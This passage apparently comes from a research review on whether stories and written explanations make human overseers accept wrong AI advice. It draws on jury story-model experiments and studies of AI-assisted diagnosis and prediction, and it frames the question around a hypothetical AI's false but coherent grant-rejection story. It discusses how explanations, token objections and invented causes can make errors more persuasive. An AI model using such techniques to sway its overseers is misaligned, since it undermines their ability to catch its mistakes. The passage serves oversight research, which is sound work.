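Averages can hide cases where telling a story makes a message less persuasive. *Strategic Storytelling*, by Krause and Rucker, reports three experiments that compared facts alone with the same facts inside a story, and varied how strong the facts were. The trade publication MediaPost describes one that advertised a fictional phone called Moonstone. The strong version could survive a fall of 30 feet, and the weak version a fall of only three. Some people read a factual advertisement, while others read a story in which Dan uses the phone to call for help after his climbing partner, Amelia, is badly hurt in a fall. The story improved people's opinion of the weak phone, which they rated at about 7 out of 10. When the facts were strong, stories made them less persuasive than they were alone.

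This pattern would leave an overseer less able to tell right advice from wrong. It could also explain some of the disagreement between studies of stories. Stories would appear to persuade in an experiment that used only weak facts and to backfire in one that used only strong facts, while an experiment that mixed the two might show no effect.

Anyone who thinks about the phone for a moment will notice that a three-foot fall is a weak selling point. But in the grant story, the low salary figure looks like a strong reason for rejection, and thinking harder about it would help only if it led the officer to the note about the charity.

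Where the facts appear in a story also matters. Krause-Galoni and Rucker, in *Fact versus Fiction*, compared advertisements that scattered arguments through a story with ones that grouped them together. Grouping made people think more about the arguments without making them less absorbed in the story, and it made strong arguments more persuasive. More thought should also make weak arguments less persuasive, which is what an overseer needs. An AI system could therefore tell the workshop's story and present its three checkable facts together, and the officer might examine them more closely than if they were spread through the text.

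### Whether the effects last

A grant officer may decide within minutes of reading a justification, so the immediate effect matters most, but a lasting effect could still influence later decisions. In Green and Brock's work, readers who were more absorbed in a story about one psychiatric patient held stronger views about psychiatric patients in general. Similarly, an officer who has read several stories about projects that failed when a coordinator left might become too suspicious of any applicant who has lost a coordinator.

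Oschatz and Marker looked at follow-ups between one day and six months after people received the message, 62 days on average. The advantage of stories over other messages was 0.14 at first and 0.16 later. On actual behaviour, which only the follow-ups measured, it was 0.15. They conclude that both kinds of message fade at about the same rate, contrary to Green and Brock's prediction. But they found that the advantage shrank by 0.002 with longer delays, which they describe as close to zero. If that figure is per day, as their coding of delays in days suggests, the advantage would shrink by 0.12 over two months, which is most of it.

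In comparisons against no message, Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.27 in measurements taken immediately and 0.20 in those taken between a week and two years later. The difference was not significant, but here too the two figures come largely from different studies. Nearly all the studies that measured both short-term and long-term effects found a decline.

### Readers who have a job to do

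Most participants in these experiments read, watched or listened to messages about health, prejudice or a product. All but two of Oschatz and Marker's studies concerned health. Researchers mainly measured opinions, plans and behaviour, and used even factual questions to test whether people had moved towards the message. These results can show that people became more accepting, but not how many wrong messages they accepted or how well they told correct messages from wrong ones.

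Rahmani and colleagues found a larger average effect in laboratory experiments (0.32) than in field experiments (0.11), where people are freer to ignore the message. Like the laboratory participants, an overseer at work has to read the text, so the smaller field estimate may not be the better guide for overseers.

Overseers also read with a critical purpose. Van Laer and colleagues combined 22 results on attention, including some from experiments that told only some readers to critique a story. Readers who gave a story more attention were more transported (*r* = 0.29), which suggests that a competing task such as critiquing makes readers less transported. Van Laer and colleagues also suggest that people may be more critical of stories that affect them personally or have an obvious commercial motive, though they had no data to test either idea.

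Green and Brock's experiments show that giving readers a task, in this case looking for difficult words, doesn't always protect them from a story's influence. With "Murder at the Mall", some students volunteered that they had tried to look for hard words but got too caught up in the story to do it. With the milder story about the boy and his dog, the same task reduced both absorption and the effect on beliefs. Looking for hard words is different from looking for errors, but the contrast suggests that readers find it easier to keep to a task when the story is less gripping, and few stories about a workshop's salary budget will be as gripping as either of these.

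## Mock-jury experiments on evidence arranged as a story

A juror's job is more like a grant officer's than any task in the persuasion experiments is. Jurors must decide whether an account is true, they know that both sides want to persuade them, and other people bear the consequences of their mistakes. Psychologists usually study jurors through mock juries, in which volunteers read or hear a summary of a trial and give a verdict. In one such experiment, everyone heard the same evidence but in different orders, and the share who voted to convict ranged from 31% to 78% depending on the order.

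### The story model

The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed the story model, their theory of how jurors decide, from interviews. For *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making* (1986), they asked people from jury pools to decide a murder case and interviewed them about it. The jurors summarised the evidence as a story rather than a list of points for and against. Those who chose different verdicts told different stories but understood the verdict options in much the same way.

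As Pennington and Hastie explain in a chapter of Klein's *Decision Making in Action* (1993), witnesses give evidence in a jumbled order and leave gaps, especially about motives. Jurors fill the gaps with what they know about similar events and what they expect a story to contain, such as a goal, an action and its consequences. The judge tells them what each verdict requires, and they look for the verdict that best fits their story. A juror might have to decide, for example, whether a man "pinned against a wall" was "unable to escape", as a plea of self-defence requires.

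In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington write that coverage, coherence and uniqueness make jurors confident in a story. Coverage is how much of the evidence the story explains. A coherent story has all the expected parts (completeness), doesn't contradict itself (consistency) and resembles other events the juror knows about (plausibility). A story is unique if the juror has no other coherent story in mind. Jurors' confidence in their verdict also depends on how well the story fits that verdict.

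The grant story does well on all of these. It explains the three facts on the list, runs from a cause to an outcome without contradicting itself, describes something that could easily happen to a small organisation, and is the only explanation on the page. It is still false, but the officer can't tell this from its coverage without reading the note about the charity. Completeness can also mislead, because adding a motive or cause makes a story more complete but, by the conjunction rule, never more probable.

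*Evidence coverage and argument skills* (2004) reports that the jurors most certain of their verdicts did not use the most evidence. Hastie and Pennington themselves concluded that consistent, plausible stories sway jurors, who give too little weight to the credibility of the sources and the strength of the inferences.

Interviews might prompt people to construct stories they would not otherwise have constructed. Pennington and Hastie checked this in the first of two experiments they published in 1988, which OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011) describes. People read 119 statements from the trial of a man called Johnson for killing a man called Caldwell, gave a verdict and then took a surprise memory test. Those who had voted guilty recognised more of the statements from the prosecution's story, and also "remembered" more statements that followed from that story but had never appeared.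 Those who had voted not guilty did the same with the defence's story. An officer who accepted the grant story might likewise remember the shortage of money as something the application mentioned.

No interviewer prompted these people to construct stories, but they could have chosen a verdict first and then constructed a story to justify it. If so, making a story easier to construct should not change the verdict.

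### The evidence-order experiment

Pennington and Hastie tested this in their second experiment, which they had already described in *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1987). They played 130 students a recording of 100 sentences summarising the Johnson trial, 50 for the prosecution and 50 for the defence. Each side's sentences were either in story order, which followed the order of events, or in witness order, which followed the order of testimony at the real trial. The prosecution's sentences always came first. The students chose a verdict of guilty of murder or not guilty, then rated their confidence and the strength of each side's case. The table shows the percentage who voted guilty.

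| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Story order helped whichever side used it. It gained the prosecution 15 points when the defence used witness order and 28 when the defence used story order. It gained the defence 32 points when the prosecution used witness order and 19 when the prosecution used story order. When both sides used the same order, the advantages roughly cancelled out. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 32 students, so the difference between 63% and 78% could be due to chance, but the difference between 31% and 78% is much too large for that.

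These effects are bigger than those in most persuasion research. Assuming jurors' belief in guilt is normally distributed, story order moved verdicts by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations for each side, while Oschatz and Marker found an advantage of 0.14 for stories over other messages. But this was one small experiment, which can easily overstate an effect, and the case was close, which left more room for order to matter.

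Both versions contained exactly the same sentences, so any causal links that only the story-order group perceived came from the listeners themselves. This makes the experiment a cleaner test of form than comparing the grant story with the list. It is also a narrower test, and it doesn't separate the effect of constructing a story from the effect of easier listening, since witness order is harder to follow.

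The results on confidence fit the model less well. Students who heard both sides in story order could easily construct two competing stories, so by the uniqueness principle they should have been less sure of their verdicts. Instead, they were more confident than the other students, whichever verdict they chose. Pennington and Hastie had not predicted this, but thought it reinforced their view that the strength of the alternative story matters. Perhaps people are simply more confident when everything they hear is easy to follow. Students' ratings of the strength of each side's case depended on the order of both sides' evidence, which fits the model better.

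### Follow-ups and later tests

In the first of three experiments published in 1992, Pennington and Hastie again varied how easily jurors could construct a story. This changed both the verdicts and how much difference evidence about credibility made. Jurors remembered the evidence equally well in every condition, so the effect on verdicts did not come from story order making one side's evidence easier to remember. *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (Qiao and Lagnado, 2025) reports that the alternative to story order this time grouped the evidence by issue. Grouping by issue is closer than witness order to an AI explanation that lists its reasons by topic.

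The other two experiments compared jurors who gave one judgement at the end with jurors who gave one after each block of evidence. Judgements at the end followed the story model, while block-by-block judgements followed a simpler rule in which jurors adjust their current opinion up or down with each new item. People may therefore rely on stories mainly when they have to take in all the evidence before deciding.

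Canter, Grieve and colleagues (2003), in *Narrative Plausibility*, tested whether the order of short statements by crime suspects affected how plausible they seemed. Eighty people in central Liverpool each rated one statement on a scale from 10 to 100. A burglary suspect's statement averaged about 69 in its natural order and 57 with its parts reversed, but a homicide suspect's statement averaged 59 in its natural order and 71 in reverse. Canter and colleagues suspected that the reversed homicide statement had happened to open with a sentence that summed up the events. When they rewrote the statement and shuffled it differently, 60 new participants rated the natural order higher, at about 67 against 54. They proposed their explanation after seeing the first results, but if it is right, a justification that opens with its conclusion might be believable without story order.

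People also construct stories about civil cases. *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) describes 20 students who thought aloud while deciding whether a company should pay punitive damages. Fifteen relied mainly on a story, three relied mainly on the legal requirements, and two fitted no category. Twelve considered whether the company's actions had caused the harm, and seven of these imagined the events without the supposed cause, asking, for instance, whether an assault in a shopping mall would still have happened if the mall had employed more guards. A grant officer could use the same test by asking whether the workshop's report would have been late even if the coordinator had stayed.

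### Rival models of juror reasoning

In the older alternatives to the story model, jurors give each item of evidence a weight and add up the weights, or they update a probability by Bayes' rule. Qiao and Lagnado compared people's judgements with Bayes' rule in a criminal case with four pieces of evidence for each side. They asked people how likely each piece, or each side's whole set, would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent. From these answers they calculated the probability of guilt each person should have reached.

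People who judged the case after each piece of evidence came close to the calculated figures. Their final estimate of the probability of guilt also depended on the order of the two sides, averaging 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. Among people who judged only after each side's full set of evidence, the order made no reliable difference. But those who heard the defence last put the probability of guilt at 50% on average, although their own answers implied 63%. When people judge a body of evidence as a whole, their conclusion can differ from the one implied by their views of its parts. Fitting the evidence into a story would explain this difference, though Qiao and Lagnado did not design the study to choose between models.

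A more recent rival, coherence-based reasoning, emphasises coherence but not stories. It holds that the evidence influences the verdict and the emerging verdict influences how people see the evidence, until the two agree. Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, tested this with a mock case about a theft from a company safe. Before seeing the trial materials, participants judged similar facts in everyday settings, such as how far to trust an eyewitness who saw someone bring flowers for a colleague. They rated the facts again after reaching a verdict, and their ratings moved towards agreement with it. Across two studies with 221 and 332 participants, evidence that came last had more influence.

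In *The Convergence of Explanatory Coherence and the Story Model*, a computer model called ECHO produced the same verdicts as Pennington and Hastie's jurors when it worked from the stories they had told. ECHO applies a theory of how well claims fit together.

If the story model is right, rearranging an AI's justification from a story into a list should make it less persuasive to the overseer. But if coherence-based reasoning is right, a list headed "Reject" could be about as persuasive as a story, because the overseer would start to see the facts below the heading as reasons for rejection.

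### Verdicts without a right answer

Pennington and Hastie's order experiment can't show whether story order made jurors better or worse at finding the truth. Whether the group with the 78% conviction rate did best or worst depends on whether Johnson committed murder or acted in self-defence. Measuring how well jurors tell guilty defendants from innocent ones requires both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and a single case can't provide both.

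Engel and colleagues came closer by using a case in which the calculated probability of guilt was above 99.9%, which made a guilty verdict almost certainly correct. But they had no matching case in which the defendant was probably innocent, so a participant who convicted everyone would have appeared highly accurate.

In *The Jury Expert*, Philip Mazzocco and Melanie Green advise lawyers to use arguments where the evidence is strong and stories where it is weak, so that the whole case seems strong. If this works, stories could make it harder for jurors to tell strong evidence from weak. The advice rests on the idea that absorption in a story prevents scrutiny, which Mazzocco and Green were still testing. In their own experiment on affirmative action, with 298 participants, stories persuaded better than arguments only among people who are easily absorbed in stories.

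### What the model predicts for an overseer

Without an AI system, the grant officer is like a juror who hears both sides in witness order, because the facts for and against the workshop are scattered through forms, reports and budget notes. If a system arranges the case for rejection as a story, the case for approval stays scattered. In the Johnson experiment, putting only the prosecution's evidence in story order raised convictions from 63% to 78%, and putting the defense's evidence in story order too lowered them to 59%. The story model therefore predicts that a single coherent account will make the officer more confident and more likely to accept the recommendation, and that adding an equally coherent opposing account, such as one from a debate between two AI systems, will reduce both effects.

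The evidence for the second half of this prediction is mixed. Two well-ordered stories led to a lower conviction rate than the prosecution's story alone, but they also made jurors more confident in their verdicts. An officer who reads two good accounts might therefore catch more errors but be more confident in any they miss. Hastie cites research by McKenzie, Lee and Chen in which a weak prosecution story led to more guilty verdicts when the defence answered with a weak story than when it offered none. Similarly, a token objection at the end of an AI system's explanation might make its recommendation more persuasive than no objection would.

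Unlike the mock jurors, who had to construct their own stories, the officer receives a finished one. That saves effort, but people may trust a story less when someone else has supplied it. The officer also has experience. When Hastie and Pennington gave two of their cases to four trial judges, the judges constructed stories too, but they spent much more time than jurors considering whether sources were credible and inferences sound, and they compared the cases with ones they had decided before. Four judges are too few to establish how experts differ from jurors.

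## Laboratory experiments on AI advice with written reasons

Laboratory experiments on AI advice, unlike the mock-jury studies of the Johnson trial, use cases with known answers, such as whether a mole was cancerous, so researchers can count how often people accept the AI's mistakes. Almost none of the explanations in these experiments were stories. In several experiments, written reasons made people follow the AI more often. Wrong advice about moles also misled lay people more when it came with a written explanation. The results for doctors look better, though partly because of how researchers measured them.

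### More acceptance, similar accuracy

Marusich and colleagues recruited 320 people online to make 20 predictions each. Half read facts about secondary-school students, such as how long they studied, and predicted who would pass a course. The others read census records and predicted who earned more than $108,000 a year. OpenAI's GPT-4o advised them and was right about 70% of the time. In each half, one group of 40 saw only the AI's prediction, and three groups also saw written reasons for it. GPT-4o had written these reasons under three instructions: to explain the prediction, to do so in a persuasive style, or to do so in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". Participants couldn't answer until the whole text had appeared, and after each answer they learned whether they had been right.

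One case was a 28-year-old executive who had made about $32,000 in capital gains and worked 28 hours a week. GPT-4o predicted that she earned more than $108,000. Its neutral explanation was a numbered list of six factors. The propaganda version opened with "Ladies and gentlemen" and praised her as a product of the American dream. This made her something like a character, but the explanation described no sequence of events.

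Her short working week counts against the prediction, and all three versions explained it away with a guess that nothing in her record supported. The guess was bonuses and stock options in the neutral version, a high hourly wage in the persuasive one, and a strategic lifestyle choice in the propaganda one. An invented cause can evidently hide a gap in a plain numbered list, as it did in the grant story.

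Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive reasons would raise reliance and lower accuracy, but accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups. People followed the AI more often when they saw neutral reasons than when they saw none, and there was weaker evidence of the same effect for mildly persuasive reasons. Extremely persuasive reasons did not raise reliance further, and average reliance fell somewhat, perhaps because people found the style unconvincing.

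In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues then looked at right and wrong advice separately. They show the result in a graph without giving the rates. People who saw only the prediction followed right advice more often than wrong advice. In the groups that saw reasons, reliance on wrong advice rose by as much as reliance on right advice, and sometimes by more. In another exploratory analysis, 24 of the 80 people without reasons and 25 of the 80 with neutral reasons were more accurate than the AI, compared with 18 and 19 in the two persuasive groups. That difference could easily be due to chance.

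Accuracy may also have changed too little for the experiment to detect. Suppose an adviser is right 70% of the time, and people start following its advice 5 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. They gain 3.5 points from the right advice and lose 1.5 from the wrong advice, so their accuracy rises by 2 points, which an experiment of this size would probably not detect.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, did find a small rise in accuracy. They asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether the prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable. An AI system gave its verdict on each price, using both the photographs and the specifications. The researchers chose the advertisements so that the AI was right on exactly 12. Half of the participants also read short explanations that argued for the AI's verdict.

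People who saw explanations accepted 74.6% of the right advice, compared with 69.9% for people who didn't. Those who saw explanations rejected 37.7% of the wrong advice, compared with 40.0% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Each participant saw only four wrong recommendations, so the margin of error is wide. Explanations could have lowered that rejection rate to about 32% or raised it to about 44%.

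Overall accuracy rose by about 3 points, but explanations didn't clearly help people tell right advice from wrong. In signal detection terms, discrimination (*d′*) was about 0.27 without explanations and 0.35 with them, poor in both cases. The criterion *c* moved from −0.39 to −0.49, meaning people accepted advice more readily. Mishra and colleagues likewise found no sign that the effect of explanations on acceptance depended on whether the advice was right. Accuracy rose mainly because the AI judged prices better than the participants did. Someone who accepted all of its advice would have been right 75% of the time, while no group averaged more than 67%.

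### Reassurance without information

Half of Mishra and colleagues' participants also saw the verdicts that the AI had reached from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. The final advice was right 75% of the time whether or not these two verdicts agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. Participants who saw the verdicts agree still trusted the advice more, accepting 80.0% of the right advice and catching 25.0% of the errors, compared with 70.8% and 37.5% for those who couldn't see them. When the verdicts conflicted, seeing them made almost no difference.

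In the story model, jurors have more confidence in an account whose parts fit together. People may find two matching verdicts reassuring for a similar reason, even though no story connects them. The same language model had produced both verdicts and could have made the same mistake twice, so they were less independent than they looked.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether an explanation has to be relevant to be reassuring. They had two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, assess forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, so the results are not evidence about people. The models received the data behind each forecast and, in some conditions, an explanation of at most six bullet points.

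In one test, both judges assessed the same forecasts without an explanation, with the matching explanation, and with one written for a different week. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the matching one and 3.90 with the mismatched one. The matching and mismatched explanations did not differ reliably in their effect on confidence, and neither improved accuracy.

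In another test, Lukassen and colleagues falsified the household's past consumption figures so that they were too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones. The judges flagged 30% of the resulting unreliable forecasts without explanations, but only 15% with them. The explanations accurately described how the forecasting model had used the false figures. A faithful explanation can expose a fault only if the reader notices a problem in what it describes, and here the explanations seem to have made strange data look normal.

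The explanations barely changed how well the judges told good forecasts from bad. Almost the whole effect was a greater readiness to say "reliable", which is the change that easy reading should produce. With explanations, the judges accepted more of the reliable forecasts (98.3% compared with 95.0%) as well as more of the unreliable ones. If accepting a reliable forecast counts as a hit, *d′* was about 1.12 without explanations and 1.08 with them, while *c* moved from −1.08 to −1.58.

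### Lay people and physicians judging skin

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) provides the clearest evidence that written explanations can increase the harm from wrong advice. In the first of its two main experiments, 623 lay people judged from photographs whether each of 12 moles was harmless or was melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They judged every photograph once without help and once with help from an AI system that was right on 10 of the 12.

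Some participants saw only the system's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, a set of similar images, or a written explanation. A language model, GPT-4V, wrote the written explanations after a separate image classifier made the prediction. The table shows how much each kind of help changed accuracy, in percentage points.

| Help from the AI | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
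| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations had the largest effects, both helpful and harmful. Compared with a prediction alone, they raised people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If these effects stayed the same whatever the AI's accuracy, written explanations would improve overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A designer who looked only at overall accuracy would choose them, even though they made people worst at catching the AI's errors. The choice also depends on which errors matter most, because AI help mostly improved judgments of harmless moles, and missing a melanoma is much worse than worrying about a harmless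 mole.

Xu and colleagues found that the misleading explanations often relied on ambiguous signs. The explanations rarely described things that weren't there. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation listed its uneven shape, colour and border as warning signs. An untrained reader could see the unevenness in the photograph and conclude that the AI was right. Checking the stated facts would not have exposed the error, because the facts were correct and only the inference from them was wrong.

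Lay people also had trouble judging the quality of the explanations. Dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, written explanations helped lay people more than heat maps or similar images did, even if the dermatologists had rated those explanations poorly. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

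Xu and colleagues suggest that these explanations persuaded people by giving them a complete and easily understood diagnostic story. Ease of reading is a plausible reason, but the explanations described no events and mostly compared a mole's features with a list of warning signs. The experiment also compared text only with pictures and with a prediction alone, not with other text. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions to GPT-4V may also have produced a confident tone.

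In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed a wide range of skin diseases from photographs, typing up to three answers for each. Without help, their first answer was correct 11.5% of the time, and AI help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was largest with a prediction alone (25.8 points) and smallest with a written explanation (17.7 points), but this difference could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed with any kind of help.

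Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the AI's errors. Their result is weaker evidence than it looks, because physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would get the same score. To measure over-reliance here, researchers would need to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong answer.

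A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is better evidence that experience helps. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, Xu explains that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while other people may treat it as part of the evidence. The grant officer may be in either position. An officer who has managed a small charity knows how organisations pay for a shared post, but a new recruit might learn about the problem from the explanation.

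### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. In each experiment, half of the participants judged a photograph before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer. The other half saw the advice at once, answered, and then reconsidered with the advice hidden. Final accuracy was almost the same in both orders, for lay people and for physicians. But when the AI was wrong, both lay people and physicians did worse if they had seen its answer first, which suggests that they did slightly better when it was right.

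Xu and colleagues measured deference as the share of participants who answered incorrectly on every case the AI got wrong. Showing the AI's answer first raised this share by an average of 8.4 percentage points among lay people, although the increase could be due to chance. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, in the group that saw written explanations. Explanations may therefore have more influence on experts who haven't yet formed their own view, which would support asking experts to commit to an answer before they see the AI's.

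The measure is rough, especially for physicians. Someone with an 11.5% chance of naming the right disease unaided has about a 78% chance of getting two cases in a row wrong, so many physicians who ignored the AI completely would count as deferential. Xu and colleagues also found that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice, but this finding has the same problem, because less accurate people are more likely to meet the definition. Low accuracy can't easily explain why the share of deferential participants changed with the order, though, because the participants who saw the AI's answer first were chosen at random.

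### Three formats for radiologists

Radiologists gained more from explanations than the physicians in Xu and colleagues' study did. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real patients from scans and brief case descriptions. A control group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats: a short answer, a ranked list of five possible diseases with a comment on each, or a step-by-step explanation of one diagnosis.

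| | Short answer | Ranked list | Step-by-step explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |
| AI's first diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists followed right diagnoses | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |
| Accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |

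The results are given as ranges because Spitzer and colleagues reported cases with right and wrong explanations separately. Only the step-by-step group was reliably more accurate than the radiologists without AI. It also did better than the short-answer group by 7.2 points and the ranked-list group by 9.7 points.

Spitzer and colleagues attribute this success to transparent reasoning, which they think helps physicians decide when to overrule the AI. Their figures support this when the comparison is with the ranked list. But radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step explanations as with short answers, so the longer explanations did not help them catch more errors, although they did follow more of the right diagnoses. Even the short answers usually contained some reasoning, so this comparison doesn't show how giving reasons differs from giving none.

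The AI's accuracy also explains part of the advantage. GPT-4 diagnosed one more patient correctly when it explained step by step than when it gave a short answer. If radiologists diagnosed that patient correctly 90% of the time with correct advice and never with wrong advice, this one case would account for 4.5 of the 7.2 points. The true contribution is probably smaller, because some radiologists would have overruled the wrong advice.

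When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right, step-by-step explanations kept their advantage. The advantage disappeared when they analyzed only the cases on which the AI was equally right or wrong in all three formats. Accuracy on those cases was 94.0% with step-by-step explanations, 95.8% with ranked lists and 89.6% with short answers. This second analysis left out the cases where AI advice made the most difference, so it may have missed a real effect.

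The ranked list did worst. This is surprising because it offered alternatives, and the jury research suggested that a coherent opposing account should make people less ready to accept the first one. But in the example that Spitzer and colleagues print, the list explains why each alternative is less likely than the first diagnosis, which makes it resemble the weak defence story that led to more guilty verdicts. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five also looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of other diseases. Sometimes the right disease was lower on the list. It was listed for 80% of patients but came first for only 65%, and radiologists still followed most of the wrong first diagnoses.

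Errors in the explanations had little effect. With the step-by-step format, radiologists followed correct diagnoses 91% of the time when the explanation was correct and 94% when it was wrong. They may have judged the diagnosis against the scan and paid less attention to the explanation. This would protect an overseer from a persuasive explanation, but it would also mean the explanation wasn't helping them check the answer.

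Explanations also had a benefit in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. The 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also had explanations, with cancers and harmless moles weighted equally. With explanations, 34 dermatologists performed better and 20 performed worse. As in the used-car experiment, a rise in overall accuracy doesn't establish that people caught more errors.

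### Explanations rewritten as stories

The experiments so far used lists of factors, short arguments or paragraphs about symptoms. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for stories instead. They gave it a model's prediction, such as whether someone was a good credit risk, and a table of how much each factor had contributed to it. GPT-4 had to write a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences about why the model might have made that prediction, using the most important factors and ending with a summary.

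More than 90% of the lay people surveyed found the stories convincing. The surveys included both right and wrong predictions, so a system that produced convincing stories could be dangerous as well as useful. But Martens and colleagues had told GPT-4 whether each prediction was right, which may have changed how it wrote about the wrong ones. A system advising a grant officer can't have that information.

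In a separate survey, 82 people saw photographs that they knew an AI system had misidentified, and each wrote a two-line account of what might have caused the mistake. They then read an account by GPT-4, and more than three-quarters found it at least as convincing as their own. The survey is a good test of whether a language model can make an error understandable, but it did not test whether people could discover the error.

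The survey closest to an overseer's job asked lay people to imagine that they worked at a bank. They answered some questions about credit decisions using a story and others using a chart of the same factors. Stories led to more correct answers about what had influenced the model. The last question asked what credit decision the participant would make. Marusich and colleagues report that stories did not change how often these decisions agreed with the AI's. This question had no right answer, so the survey did not measure whether people followed the AI less when it was wrong.

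The comparison with a chart also changes two things at once, because the story version is written in prose and may also tell a story. *LLMs for XAI* (2024) describes a small pilot with the same limitation. Twelve participants preferred prose explanations overall and four preferred bar graphs, but participants gave only opinions and made no decisions.

Many texts that researchers call stories also recount few events. A credit model takes in a person's age, savings and loan size all at once, so these factors have no order in time. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* describes narrative explanations as story-like because they state cause-and-effect relationships between these inputs and the model's decision. Those causes act inside a calculation, so a true story about the applicant would need facts that the model never received.

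### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have compared how many errors overseers catch when an AI's reasons are written as a story and when the same reasons are not. The table summarises what the main experiments measured instead.

| Study | Task | Participants | Form of explanation | Effect on right advice | Effect on wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marusich and colleagues | Predict course results or incomes | 320 people online | Factors, as a list or paragraphs | Followed more often | Followed more often, by as much or more (exploratory) |
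| Mishra and colleagues | Judge used-car prices | 240 people with experience of used cars | Short argument for the verdict | Accepted 74.6%, against 69.9% without reasons | Rejected 37.7%, against 40.0% (no clear change) |
| Xu and colleagues | Identify melanoma | 623 lay people | Paragraph about warning signs | Accuracy +13.4 points, against +8.6 with a prediction only | Accuracy −21.1 points, against −14.6 |
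| Xu and colleagues | Diagnose skin diseases | 153 primary care physicians | Paragraph about visible signs | Smallest overall gain of the four kinds of help, perhaps by chance | Little change in accuracy, which was already low |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Diagnose patients from scans | 101 radiologists | Step-by-step points under headings | Followed 91–94%, against 81–90% with a short answer | Followed 30%, against 25–31% |
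| Martens and colleagues | Understand a credit model | Lay people | Prose "story" about factors | Not measured | Not measured |
| Lukassen and colleagues | Spot unreliable forecasts | Two language models, no people | Up to six bullet points | Accepted 98.3%, against 95.0% without text | Accepted 85%, against 70% |

*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) compared lists of important factors, rules, and statements of what would have changed the prediction. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations based on features with ones based on examples. Examples made people more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right, but less likely to keep their own right answer when the AI was wrong. The styles in each study contain different information, so neither study can isolate the effect of arranging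 the same information as a story.

Cedro and Martens came closer when they wrote the same credit decision as a description and as a narrative, but they compared the two kinds of text with automatic measures. One measure shuffles an explanation's sentences and calculates how much harder the text becomes for a language model to predict. With *P* for perplexity, a measure of how surprising the model finds a text,

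$$\text{continuous structure rate} = \frac{P_{\text{shuffled}} - P_{\text{ordered}}}{P_{\text{ordered}}}$$

If shuffling raises perplexity from 20 to 25, for example, the rate is 0.25. Shuffling should disrupt a narrative more than a list, because each sentence in a narrative depends on the ones before it. Researchers can use the measure to confirm that two texts differ in structure, but not to learn how that difference affects readers.

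An experimenter could adapt Pennington and Hastie's evidence-order experiment to test whether story order affects oversight. Overseers would read the same sentences either in the order of events or grouped by topic, and the experimenter would count how often they checked the advice and how many errors they accepted. The sentences would have to make sense in both orders. A third group would see only the recommendation, so that the experimenter could also measure the effect of giving reasons.

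Credit records and student data are poor material for such an experiment because they describe a person at one moment. Medical histories are better because they cover events over time. In one of Spitzer and colleagues' cases, a patient had been blind in one eye for years before it became painful, and scans then found signs of cancer in other parts of her body. GPT-4's step-by-step explanation sorted these facts under headings such as "Imaging Findings", but they could easily have formed a story.

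## Field studies of professionals reviewing AI output

In one experiment, 228 people screened real applications to MIT Solve, a programme that funds projects with a social purpose, a task very close to a grant officer's job. Participants passed or failed applications either alone, with a recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4, or with the recommendation and written reasons. They followed the recommendation more often when it came with reasons, mainly when it was to reject, but their decisions were no better. In a second study, management consultants questioned GPT-4's analysis of a business case, and it responded with increasingly long defences of its answers.

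### The MIT Solve experiment

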